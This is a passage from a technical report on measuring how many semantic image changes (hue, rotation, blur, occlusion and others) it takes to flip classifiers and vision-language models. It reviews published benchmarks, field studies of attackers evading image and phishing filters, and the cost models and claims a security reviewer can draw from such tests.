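### The nearest published curve

No published study was found that reports R(k) exactly as defined here, but Hsiung and colleagues came close by measuring the accuracy of several ImageNet networks as they added changes one at a time to their composite attack.

One of the networks had learned from such attacks. In ordinary adversarial training, a network learns from pictures that an attack has altered to fool it, usually with pixel noise. Hsiung and colleagues extend this to combinations of changes and call the result generalized adversarial training. If θ stands for the network's parameters, L for its error, x for a training picture, y for its label and x′ for a picture the attacker can make from x, the aim is to find

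min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ of L(f_θ(x′), y) ].

The inner part looks for the most damaging picture and the outer part adjusts the network to cope with it. In practice, training works like this:

1. Start from a network that already resists L∞ noise, because training from scratch was unstable.
2. For each batch of pictures, choose an order for the changes, either at random or with the learned ordering that the attack uses.
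3. Adjust each change in turn for seven gradient steps to raise the error. Continue even if the label flips, so that the network learns from every change.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to lower its error on the altered pictures, and move on to the next batch.

Training on ImageNet took about three days on 64 graphics processors. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each of three networks of the same design labelled correctly. Each row adds one change to the changes in the rows above it.

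| Changes in the attack | Ordinary training | Trained against L∞ noise | Generalized adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 62.4 | 60.0 |
| Hue | 50.9 | 38.1 | 51.0 |
| + saturation | 45.8 | 33.9 | 48.2 |
| + rotation | 33.4 | 21.9 | 44.5 |
| + brightness | 25.8 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| + contrast | 21.1 | 9.0 | 38.9 |
| + L∞ noise | 0.0 | 2.8 | 11.8 |

The ordinary network is 16 points more accurate than the specially trained one on unaltered pictures, equally accurate when the attacker can change hue, and 18 points less accurate when the attacker can change all five features. When the attacker can change hue, the attack success rate is 34.3% for the ordinary network and 17.7% for the other. Their accuracy is still equal because the ordinary network classified more of the unaltered pictures correctly.

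These figures are only upper limits on R(k), because each row applies the same set of changes to every picture. The ordinary network's R(1) is therefore at most 50.9% and may be much lower. The row with all five features doesn't have this problem, because there is only one set of five, but its figure is still an upper limit on R(5).

The choice of changes can greatly affect accuracy, even when the number of changes stays the same. One CIFAR-10 network trained against noise labelled 30.0% of pictures correctly when the attack combined hue, saturation and L∞ noise, but only 10.1% when it combined brightness, contrast and L∞ noise.

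### The CARBEN leaderboard

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *CARBEN*, turned the composite attack into a public benchmark with a leaderboard. Its "semantic" attack uses hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast, and its "full" attack adds L∞ noise. The leaderboard also gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard group of pixel-noise attacks. These were the top three ImageNet entries in 2022:

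| Training | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Semantic attack | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized adversarial training | 59.96 | 20.94 | 36.21 | 11.65 |
| Against pixel noise | 62.42 | 28.94 | 8.95 | 3.13 |
| Against pixel noise, wider network | 68.41 | 38.14 | 9.82 | 1.26 |

The top network is about four times as accurate as the other two under the semantic attack, but the least accurate under AutoAttack. It was trained on the same kind of composite attack that the leaderboard uses, so its lead doesn't show how accurate it would be under other named changes.

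Calling 11.65% an estimate of R(6) would be misleading, even though the full attack makes six changes, because a count that treats noise as one more feature will mostly reflect the noise. The attacker sets a single amount for hue or rotation but a separate amount for every pixel value in the noise. Adding noise to the other five changes cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 21.1% to zero, and every three-change attack that included noise also cut it to zero.

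The semantic attack gives 36.21% on the leaderboard and 38.9% in the longer paper for what appears to be the same network. The paper reports that results for this network varied by ±2.0 points between runs, while results for the other two networks in its ImageNet table that were trained against attacks varied by 0.1 points or less. A tester therefore can't assume the search is equally consistent on every classifier.

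Hsiung and colleagues also re-ranked the ten CIFAR-10 models that best resisted pixel noise, using their own attacks. The correlation between the pixel-noise ranking and the new one was 0.16 for the semantic attack and 0.38 for the full attack, where 1 would mean the same order. They conclude that testing with pixel noise alone is incomplete. That is probably right, but ten models are too few to distinguish either correlation from zero, and all ten were chosen because they resisted pixel noise well.

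### Averages over single changes

Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, in *Beyond Lp Norms*, tested a much longer list of 24 changes, covering geometry, noise, blur, light and weather. They applied one change at a time, trying 50 random amounts on each picture and keeping the most damaging. An ImageNet network trained only on unaltered pictures labelled 68.4% of such pictures correctly, and its accuracy averaged 21.4% across the 24 changes.

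That average differs from R(1) because an attacker doesn't choose a change at random. A coarse form of random noise alone cut the network's accuracy to 0.1%. If people could still recognise those pictures, R(1) for this list is at most 0.1%, even though the network still classifies about a fifth of pictures correctly on average.

The researchers then trained a network on all 24 changes by applying one of them, at a random amount, to each training picture. Its average rose to 50.0%, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures rose slightly, to 71.8%. The gain on unaltered pictures is less impressive because the first network had trained without the usual edits to its training pictures. Coarse noise, clouds, fog and several kinds of geometric distortion remained the most damaging changes, so R(1) for the trained network is probably well below 50.0%.

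On a ten-class version of ImageNet, training on one random amount of change per picture gave about the same robustness as training on the worst of ten amounts, and used a sixth of the computation.

### Counts of facial attributes

*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) reports results by the number of attributes the attacker could edit in a picture of a face. The attacks used generative models with adjustable controls for attributes such as glasses, age and the shape of the nose. The target network classified faces as male or female with 99.7% accuracy. The table shows some of the results on 500 pictures, as the percentage still labelled correctly after a gradient search and after the worst of ten random edits.

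| Attributes the attacker could edit | Generative model | Gradient search | Worst of ten random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | Single-attribute | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Age | Single-attribute | 35.0 | 96.0 |
| Nose shape | Single-attribute | 14.0 | 90.0 |
| Glasses, age, smile | Three-attribute | 3.0 | 87.0 |
| Glasses, age, nose shape | Three single-attribute models in a chain | 18.0 | 55.6 |
| Glasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | AttGAN | 70.4 | 32.8 |
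| The same five and eyebrows | AttGAN | 39.4 | 40.4 |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that attacks become more effective as the number of attributes increases. They also prove that, for a simple linear classifier, the margin that guarantees a low error rate shrinks as the number of adjustable directions grows. But the table supports their conclusion about attacks less well than it first appears to.

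Changing nose shape alone cut accuracy to 14.0%, while changing glasses, age and nose shape together cut it only to 18.0%. An attacker with all three controls could have changed only nose shape, so either the search missed some attacks or passing the picture through two extra generative models made it easier for the network to classify correctly.

The result for eyebrows has a bigger problem, because the 31-point drop in accuracy from adding them, from 70.4% to 39.4%, came from a poor gradient search with the other five attributes. Ten random edits to those five had already lowered accuracy to 32.8%, so the attacker didn't need eyebrows.

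Results from different generative models can't form one curve because the models differ in how far each control can move and what else it alters. Changing three attributes lowered accuracy to 3.0% with one model, while changing six lowered it only to 39.4% with another. Some of the edits may also not preserve the image's content, since a moustache could affect how a person would classify the face too.

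Counterfactual explanation explains a classifier's decision by showing a slightly altered picture that gets a different label. Researchers who apply it to faces sometimes report a similar number, the mean number of attributes changed. A separate network judges which attributes are present in the original and the altered picture, and the researchers average the number of differences.

This figure counts the changes one method made, and a different method might have needed fewer, so it is not an average of feature robustness. It also depends on the network that recognises the attributes, which can miss a change or detect one that isn't there. Joshi and colleagues note that attributes can't be perfectly separated in practice, so one deliberate edit may add several changes to the count.

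### Vision-language models

Recent work has moved from classifiers with a fixed list of labels to vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. If the questions are multiple-choice, a tester can treat the chosen option as the label and still count the changes needed to alter it.

Most of these studies test classifiers on changes that are easier to withstand than an attack. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced ImageNet-C, distinguishes average performance on common corruptions from worst-case performance against changes tailored to the classifier. An accuracy score under fixed corruptions measures average performance, while a feature robustness curve measures worst-case performance.

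*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) gives the most detailed results for named changes. It tested 11 open-weight models with 49 changes, applied one at a time. Forty-two of the changes came in three strengths, and the other seven, such as turning a picture upside down, were either on or off. On MMBench, a set of questions that usually require looking at the picture, nine models answered 85.3% to 90.7% correctly without changes. The most damaging change lowered the accuracy of each of these models by between 26.3 and 33.9 points.

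The worst change lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-30B, the most accurate model, from 90.7% to 61.3%. If people could still answer the questions from those pictures, the model's R(1) is at most 61.3%, and probably lower, because Saxena and colleagues applied the same change to every picture.

How strong a change looked was a poor guide to the damage it did. Severe darkening caused an average drop of 1.6 points, while the mildest setting of glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, caused a drop of 8.1. Stronger glass blur did less harm than the mild setting. A tester who tries only the strongest setting of each change would therefore miss attacks on these models, as with rotation on older networks.

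Turning pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, and mirroring them did so by 6.9 points. Saxena and colleagues attribute the first drop to a strong bias in the models toward the usual orientation of objects. Part of the second drop may occur simply because mirroring a picture changes the correct answer to a question about what is on the left.

A vision-language model can also keep its answer because it didn't need the picture. On MMMU-Pro, a set of harder questions from academic subjects, Molmo2-8B answered 31.2% correctly with the pictures and 23.8% without them. No change to the pictures lowered its accuracy by more than 5.6 points, but this is weak evidence of robustness because most of its correct answers could have come from the text. To account for this, Saxena and colleagues divide each loss by the benefit the model gets from seeing the picture. A tester counting features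 could use only the questions that the model gets right with the picture and wrong without it.

The models had between 4 and 30 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the largest current systems would do. Size alone made little difference within this group. The share of changes that caused a severe loss on MMBench was 3.8% for both the smallest and the largest Qwen model. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) also found such models fairly robust to many common corruptions, with exceptions including noise, blur and snow.

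Combined changes have had less attention. *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (2021) was an early test of image classifiers on fixed pairs of changes, such as salt-and-pepper noise with rotation. *SpaceDG* (2026) tests spatial reasoning under six realistic mixtures, including night photography and hazy long-distance views, and reports an average accuracy of 37.0% for its base model. Each mixture has one main change at full strength and one or two weaker ones, so this figure doesn't correspond to a particular point on a curve.

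*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) includes a small experiment on pairs and triples of changes to pictures that contain text. Three changes together mostly did about as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, or less. The lowest accuracy came from a pair, pixelation with snow. The choice of changes mattered more than the number, although the experiment covered only one model, one dataset and one strength.

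Other studies increase the strength of the changes rather than their number. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) applies blur, noise, compression and reduced resolution together, and strengthens all four until the model no longer recognises the subject. *BRUCE* (2026) tests blur, low contrast, cropping and rotation one at a time, and also increases severity. The levels in such tests measure strength, so failing at level three does not mean that a model has survived two changes. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, all four changes are present from level one.

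### Does training raise the whole curve?

Compared with training against noise, generalized adversarial training raised accuracy at every number of changes Hsiung and colleagues tested except zero. The gain grew from 13 percentage points with one change to 30 with five. Compared with ordinary training, it barely raised accuracy with one change and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 16 points. On CIFAR-10, too, accuracy under the five-feature attack rose from 44.2% to about 66%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 95.2% to about 82%.

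But the network had trained on every change in the test. Sehwag and colleagues instead trained a separate ImageNet network on each of their 24 changes and attacked it with all the others. Robustness to other changes in the same group, such as shearing for a network trained on rotation, rose by 6 to 20 points on average, depending on the group. Robustness to changes in different groups, such as fog for that same network, fell by an average of 0.25 points.

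Adding one feature that the network wasn't trained on can lower every point on the curve after R(0). Suppose a network keeps its label on 39% of pictures when an attacker changes all five features it trained on, and the tester then adds occlusion to the features the attacker can change. If occlusion alone leaves only 30% of pictures correctly labelled, R(1) and every later point are at most 30%.

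A separate question is whether a network that has seen changes one at a time can handle them together. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained networks on six single changes, including blur, inverted colours and a quarter turn, and tested them on 160 combinations of two to six changes. Unusually, they grouped the results by the number of changes, but they averaged over combinations instead of looking for the worst one.

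Training a network to represent a picture the same way before and after each change helped only slightly with combinations of changes. A network with a separate module to undo each change did consistently better, but the researchers knew which changes were present and switched on the matching modules. An attacker wouldn't supply that information, so the network would first have to identify the changes.

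*SpaceDG* gives more encouraging evidence for ordinary photography. Training on degraded pictures improved results on mixtures of degradations as well as on single ones, particularly for haze, compressed portraits, and motion blur with poor focus. The mixtures are fixed, so this doesn't show that the trained model would withstand someone searching for the worst combination.

A newer kind of defence tries to ignore irrelevant changes without training on each one. *SSCD* (Nguyen, Thaker and colleagues, ICLR 2026) uses a language model to list visual concepts that matter for the task, such as the parts of a dog. A vision-language model then represents the picture and the concepts as lists of numbers in the same space. The method describes the picture as a combination of a few relevant concepts plus a remainder, and a linear classifier chooses the label from the concepts alone. If an attacker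 adds snow to a picture of a dog, the snow should end up in the remainder.

Nguyen and colleagues report that their defence's accuracy under semantic attacks on ImageNet compares favourably with that of other defences. In principle it could help with several changes at once, because snow and dusk can both go into the remainder. Occlusion looks harder, since covering a dog's head removes relevant concepts and doesn't add irrelevant ones. A tester couldn't check this with one accuracy figure, and would need to measure the defence with one, two and more changes, including some that leave the background alone.

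### Results that mislead

| Result | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers look equal because their medians match | Their curves cross | Publish every point |
| A small lead looks real | The interval for the paired difference includes zero | Test more images |
| A low attack success rate hides a poor classifier | Low accuracy on unaltered images | Report R(0) and R(k) as well |
| An average over single changes passes for R(1) | One change does far more damage than the average | Let the attacker choose the change for each image |
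| A curve falls too slowly | Each point allows only one fixed set of changes | Search every set of that size |
| An extra feature seems to make attacks much stronger | A different search did as well without it | Run every search on every set and keep all successes |
| Training seems to have solved the problem | The test uses only changes from the training | Add features the classifier has not seen |
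| A vision-language model seems to resist every change | It answers nearly as well without the picture | Keep only questions that need the picture |

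## What the number says about real attackers

The people known to evade image filters mostly use ordinary edits, such as blurring, rotating or covering part of a picture. They usually don't have access to the filter's parameters, and they don't mind if the edit is obvious as long as viewers can still see what the picture shows. A feature robustness test lets its attacker make similar visible edits, so its result should be more relevant to these people than a result for invisible pixel noise. Field studies give good evidence that real attackers use these kinds of edits, but much weaker evidence that the number of edits needed limits them.

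### Realistic rules for attackers

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which restrictions real attackers face. They describe five sets of rules:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given picture with no change that a person could detect | None that the researchers found compelling |
| A given picture with any change that preserves its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
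| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise worn past face-recognition cameras and security guards |
| Any input with the required content | Spam, or any banned picture posted to cause offence |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Most research on defences at the time came closest to the strictest rules, under which the attacker received a random picture and could make only changes with a small pixel norm. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to follow these rules, and found none. For example, people watching a pirated boxing match don't mind odd cropping or a wide border, so the pirate has no reason to hide the edits.

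Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether an attacker would bother to exploit a classifier's weaknesses. Researchers often motivate their work with a stop sign altered so subtly that a self-driving car misreads it but people don't. Making such a sign takes a lot of skill, and it may not work in different light or from another angle. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

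In a feature robustness test, the attacker may change an image only in ways that preserve its content. Gilmer and colleagues consider this the most restrictive rule that is still easy to justify for security, so the test is more realistic than one that limits changes to a small pixel norm. It still favors the classifier, because many real attackers can also choose the picture or make a new one.

### Edited pictures on social media

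Gilmer and colleagues call their examples sketches, but Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, examined images that attackers had actually posted. They downloaded 4,042,698 images from popular posts on Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, two Chinese platforms that ban pornography, and searched them for pornographic advertisements. Their program kept pictures with text or a QR code, found the people in them, and checked each person separately for explicit content. It then ran four existing filters, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept the pictures that at least one of them missed.

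That left 4,353 pictures, which the researchers sorted by type of edit. One picture can count towards several types.

| Type of edit | Share of evasive pictures |
|---|---|
| Noise | 48.9% |
| Occlusion | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blur | 19.0% |
| Colour change | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 3.0% |
| Transparency and overlay | 1.0% |

Nearly all of these could go on a tester's list. The counts behind the table add up to 5,897, or about 1.4 types per picture, so long combinations were not typical. But 816 pictures, about 19%, combined at least three types, and the advertisers evidently thought these pictures would still attract customers. This weakens the assumption, borrowed from spam filtering, that each extra change makes the attacker lose part of the message.

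These figures count the changes that advertisers used, which may be more than they needed. An advertiser who added noise, blur and a sticker might have got past the filter with the sticker alone. Yuan and colleagues did not test this by removing changes one at a time, so the study doesn't give the feature robustness of any image.

All four filters missed the same 35.6% of the pictures, and the best single filter caught 39.7%. Both figures make the filters look worse than they are, because the study left out every picture that all four caught.

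Yuan and colleagues also looked for pictures that got past all four filters with almost invisible changes, which would suggest a gradient attack, and found none. To check that their program could detect such pictures, they made 200 with a standard gradient method, and the program flagged 196. This is fairly good evidence that these advertisers weren't using such attacks, but it covers only one trade on two platforms.

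### Phishing pages

A phishing page imitates a company's website to steal passwords. Visual phishing detectors compare a page's logo or whole appearance with those of known brands, and raise an alarm if the page matches a brand but isn't at that brand's web address. An attacker therefore wants a page that people recognise but the detector doesn't.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then studied data from a security company's phishing detector, which gave uncertain results for some 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone. The vast majority of these were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found techniques that attackers had known for decades.

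An attacker who used gradients successfully might never appear in an incident database. Apruzzese and colleagues answer their own question about real attackers with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports that there is still no concrete evidence of a real network intruder using gradients to avoid detection.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, worked with far more data. They collected 451,514 phishing pages that people had reported between July 2021 and July 2023. On pages imitating brands that the detectors already knew, six detectors missed an average of 33.8%, even after the researchers had updated the reference pictures. They then examined 1,000 misses per detector by hand. These are the results for the four detectors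 that rely on logos, with some of the researchers' categories combined:

| What the missed page looked like | PhishIntention | Phishpedia | PhishZoo | Involution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo similar to the real one | 44.5% | 26.4% | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| Change of colour, size or position, blur, pop-up or covering | 16.7% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 14.5% |
| Outdated logo | 15.4% | 19.4% | 0.8% | 10.2% |
| No logo | 4.4% | 8.8% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
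| Other or unspecified visible difference | 19.0% | 32.4% | 22.9% | 46.5% |

A typical list of changes for photographs, with colour, geometry, blur and occlusion, would cover at most 16.7% of any detector's misses. The tester's list has to suit the kind of picture as well as the kind of attacker. An outdated logo may not be a deliberate evasion, since a phisher who copied an old page would also produce one.

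The misses with similar logos are harder to interpret. Where the detector had found the right logo, its similarity score was usually just below the threshold for an alarm. Ji and colleagues suggest that attackers may be making subtle changes to keep the score below the threshold. But many misses would fall just below it even if nobody had planned them, so the scores are weak evidence of intent.

The same researchers also made altered pages for 110 brands, using at most two kinds of visible edit at once. When they paired the pages with fake web addresses, Phishpedia caught 67.7% of pages with unaltered logos, 58.8% with noise designed to fool classifiers, and 53.0% with visible edits. The figures for PhishIntention were 23.9%, 21.0% and 18.6%. On average, visible edits therefore reduced detection more than noise did. The effect varied widely by type of edit, with Phishpedia catching 65.9%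 of pages with rotated logos but only 11.4% of pages with the most damaging edit.

A phishing page must get past the detector and then deceive a person. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) asked 126 people about real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, while others were easy to recognise. This supports checking labels with people, because an altered page that no victim would believe shouldn't lower the detector's count.

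None of these field data are later than July 2023, so they are a weak guide to the tools that attackers use now.

### Filters that fail on unaltered pictures

The easiest attack is to change nothing and hope the filter makes a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and it succeeds on every image with a feature robustness of zero.

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) labelled 10,146 pictures as safe or unsafe, in 11 categories such as violence, hate and self-harm, and tested eight classifiers on them. They scored each classifier with F1, which combines the share of unsafe pictures it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The best classifier, OpenAI's GPT-4V, scored 0.709 overall, with 0.847 for sexual pictures and 0.423 for hateful ones.

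In the hateful category, GPT-4V missed 14.4% of unsafe pictures and wrongly flagged 42.5% of safe ones. Q16, a smaller classifier that researchers often use, missed 30.6% and wrongly flagged 16.6%. Someone who posted five independently chosen hateful pictures, all unedited, would get at least one past Q16 about 84% of the time. For a filter like Q16, R(0) is a more urgent problem than the rest of the curve.

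Some of these misses reflect disagreement about what is hateful, since the people who labelled the pictures agreed with each other only moderately. GPT-4V is also an old model, so its scores don't show how well the best current filters work.

Qu and colleagues noticed that the classifiers often failed on AI-generated pictures in an artistic style and on grids of several pictures. They tested both properties on three classifiers trained on real photographs, using 17 originals and 153 variations with the same content. Accuracy generally fell as the style became stronger or the grid larger. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a list of colours, angles and blurs could miss changes that affect these classifiers.

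### Fewest changes and lowest cost

Even with the right list, the smallest set of changes may not be the one an attacker would choose. For example, an attacker might need a minute each to change brightness, contrast and saturation on a phone, but an hour to occlude an object by putting a physical cover on it and photographing it again. The three phone edits would then be much less work than the one occlusion.

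If c(S) is the cost of making all the changes in a set S, the cost of the cheapest successful attack on an image x is

C(x) = min { c(S) : S ⊆ F and S works }.

This is the definition of feature robustness with the cost of the set in place of its size. The two measures can rank images in opposite orders:

| Image | The only minimal set that works | Feature robustness | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
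| Cup | Occlusion | 1 | 60 minutes |
| Lamp | Brightness, contrast and saturation | 3 | 3 minutes |

It takes one change to flip the cup's label and three to flip the lamp's, but the lamp's three changes together cost a twentieth as much. If both sets of changes worked on the same image, its feature robustness would be one, but a sensible attacker would make the three changes because they cost less.

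The count is a better guide when the features cost about the same. Suppose that costs add up and that every feature costs at least a and at most b. Then

a × r(x) ≤ C(x) ≤ b × r(x).

The lower limit holds because any successful set contains at least r(x) features. The upper limit holds because the attacker can always use a smallest successful set, which has r(x) features. If b is less than twice a, an image with a count of one is always easier to attack than an image with a count of two. For counts of two and three, b must be less than one and a half times a. If a is 1 minute and b is 60 minutes, the limits are far too wide to guarantee either ordering.

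A tester can deal with this objection by giving each feature a weight for how hard it is for an attacker to use. If the tester has published the results for every set of features on every image, readers can put in their own weights and find the successful set with the lowest total weight without running new attacks.

Finding good weights is the difficult part, which is why Biggio and colleagues counted features. Researchers have done little to solve this problem. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

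The number of queries, meaning inputs submitted to the classifier, is a common proxy for an attacker's effort, but it can also mislead. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. If time mattered more than queries, the third-placed team's attack may well have taken less effort. A tester can try a range of plausible weights and report the comparisons that hold for all of them.

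Making three changes may also take an attacker less than three times the effort of making one. One phone filter can change brightness, contrast and saturation together, and a program that edits one picture can edit thousands. In Yuan and colleagues' study, one advertising campaign used 1,238 variants of the same picture, and one advertisement appeared 4,171 times. When an attacker can reuse a successful edit that often, the effort of adding a second or third change hardly matters.

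### Choosing the picture and trying again

A feature robustness curve counts each test image separately, as if the attacker had to use that one. That fits an attacker who wants to post a compromising picture of a particular person. But a spammer can try several pictures and needs only one advertisement to get through.

One change flips 20 of classifier A's 95 correctly labelled images. If an attacker draws n images independently from a similar collection, and each flips with probability p, the chance that at least one flips is

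1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With five images, the chance that at least one label flips is 1 − (75 ÷ 95)⁵, or about 69%. If the attacker may make two changes to each image, which flip 50 of the 95 images, the chance rises to 98%. For classifier B, where one change flips 8 of 90 images, it is 37%. B still does better, but its failure rate of 8.9% per image is much less reassuring when the attacker can try five images.

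Real attempts are rarely independent. Five photographs of the same object in the same light may all flip or all keep their labels, so the attacker's chance of success against classifier A could be as low as 21%. But an attacker can also do better than picking pictures at random by trying them on a similar classifier first and submitting only the promising ones. An attacker who can use any picture in a collection will look for the one that needs the fewest changes. In the running example, that picture needs none, because the classifier already gets five of the 100 images wrong.

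R(1) also errs in the other direction, by overstating what a real attacker can do. It is calculated as if the attacker always finds the right change and the right amount whenever they exist. Finding them may take dozens of attempts per picture, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social media site might ban somebody after the first forbidden upload. An attacker with one guess is much weaker than the one in the test.

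The number of attempts makes a large difference to how often an attacker succeeds, as Engstrom and colleagues' random and grid searches showed. A tester can therefore publish the curve for several limits on attempts, such as one, ten and a thousand submissions per picture. The tester must also state how the attacker chooses what to submit, because ten informed guesses will usually do better than ten random ones.

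The budget should apply to the attacker as a whole, not to each account. Yuan and colleagues traced their advertisements to 3,080 accounts on Baidu Tieba. Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of them by the end of August 2018, but the advertisers had many to spare. A site that can connect these accounts can keep the attacker's total budget low. Facebook's spam detection works partly this way, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, with early layers that aim to stop attacks at scale before more complex models examine what remains. Testing the classifier alone leaves out that protection.

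### Changes that are not on the list

An attacker doesn't have to use the features on the tester's list. Instead of changing the brightness of a dog photograph, the attacker could put a traffic cone next to the dog. An attack that adds or changes a recognisable object or pattern is called a feature-level adversary. Here "feature" means the object or pattern, which the attacker can invent, rather than a property on the tester's list.

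Dunn and colleagues attacked the volcano image this way, adding lava and a rocky outcrop. The new object may not need careful design. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving one object around in the background sometimes made a detector miss or mislabel other objects.

They also tested how well a defence against one kind of attack copes with another. They took a network trained to resist L∞ noise of up to 0.3 on handwritten digits, which was the best defence of its type at the time and which nobody had broken under those rules. Then they tried two changes that its training had not covered:

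- They altered the background as much as they liked but left the digit and a margin around it alone. The network's accuracy fell to 0%.
- They drew a line across the picture at a random angle. This needed no access to the network's parameters, and the median number of attempts before the network made a mistake was six.

A person could still read the digits in both cases. Sehwag and colleagues' results showed a similar gap between groups of named changes.

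Some attacks don't resemble image edits. In the laboratory study *I can't recognize (yet)*, Yuan, Rado and colleagues used a kind of attack that earlier evaluations of visual phishing detectors had not covered. In some tests, it reduced the detection rate of leading detectors from 100% to 0%.

Making the list of features longer helps up to a point. SeFaR found features that its users had not listed, and an operator can add edits that appear in real uploads. But the settings for "insert an object" would include every object at every size and position, so this one feature might be enough to change the label of nearly every image. R(1) would then be close to zero for most classifiers and would no longer distinguish them.

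An open-ended test is more useful as a separate result. After fixing the list and measuring the curve, the tester gives a group of people the same images and a set amount of time to make any change they like, provided that other people would still give the picture its original label. The tester then reports the share of images for which nobody managed to change the classifier's label, and describes each new kind of change. The tester can also keep some listed features secret from the classifier's developers until the test, which shows whether the training helps with changes it did not include.

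Successful attacks in such a test reveal real weaknesses, whatever the curve looks like. Failed attacks give only limited reassurance, because the next group may find a better attack. Certificates don't remove this uncertainty, since they cover only the listed features.

How much this matters also depends on whether the defender sees the attack before building the model. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender who does can collect examples of the attack and train on them. A spam filter's operator can keep doing this, and may reasonably concentrate on the edits attackers currently use. Waiting for the first attack is not good enough if one unexpected failure could do serious harm.

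### Attacks and accidents

The single change that flips an image's label may be common or very rare in ordinary photographs.

Suppose a classifier mislabels a cup only when the picture is rotated between four and six degrees clockwise, and mislabels a lamp whenever the picture is rotated more than half a degree in either direction. Both images have a feature robustness of one. If the tilt of a hand-held camera follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of two degrees, the classifier will get the cup wrong about 2% of the time and the lamp about 80% of the time. An attacker can flip either label by choosing the angle, even though accidental tilt will rarely change the cup's label.

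The curve gives an upper bound on the rate of accidental errors. If ordinary conditions vary at most k features, keep them within their ranges and preserve the true label, the error rate on similar images cannot exceed 1 − R(k), because R(k) already accounts for the worst such changes. But ordinary conditions tend to vary every feature a little. For classifier A, k would have to be five, giving a bound of 78%, which is too high to be useful. The bound is guaranteed only if the curve comes from certificates.

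To estimate how often the classifier will fail by accident, the tester should instead collect ordinary pictures from the place where it will work, or apply randomly chosen changes in realistic proportions, and count the errors.

Choosing between classifiers may require knowing their accuracy on both unaltered and attacked pictures. Suppose a share q of pictures comes from attackers who always find the worst single change, and the rest are unaltered. Classifier A labels 95 − 20q percent of them correctly, and classifier B labels 90 − 8q percent correctly. B makes fewer errors only if q is more than 5 ÷ 12, or about 42%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for pixel noise, in which a specially trained network was worth choosing over an ordinary one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

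On most photo-sharing sites, attacks probably make up far less than 42% of uploads, so A would make fewer errors in total. B could still be the better choice if a missed attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake. The operator has to estimate how often attacks happen and how much harm they do, because testing the classifier can't measure either.

### Claims a security reviewer can make

A reviewer who has the full results for classifier A can make several useful claims, provided that each one names the feature set and the ranges:

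- **A weakness exists.** "One listed change is enough to flip 20 of these 95 images." The saved attacks prove this once people have confirmed that the true labels survived.
- **A set of changes is safe for an image.** "No pair of listed changes can flip this image." This needs a certificate for every pair, and it applies only to the certified classifier.
- **One classifier resists listed changes better than another.** The searches must be equally thorough, and the interval for the difference must exclude zero. The claim applies only at the number of changes tested.
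- **A repair worked.** The reviewer can repeat the test after retraining and see whether the curve has risen. New attacks are necessary, because the old ones may fail only because the classifier has changed slightly.

The count alone doesn't show how much time or money an attack would take, or what share of real attackers would succeed. Estimating time and money requires measurements of both, while estimating the success rate requires a retry budget and evidence about which pictures and edits attackers use. A reviewer shouldn't describe a filter as secure against three changes because its median count is four. Half or more of the correctly labelled images may survive three changes, but an attacker who can choose the picture will use one that doesn't.
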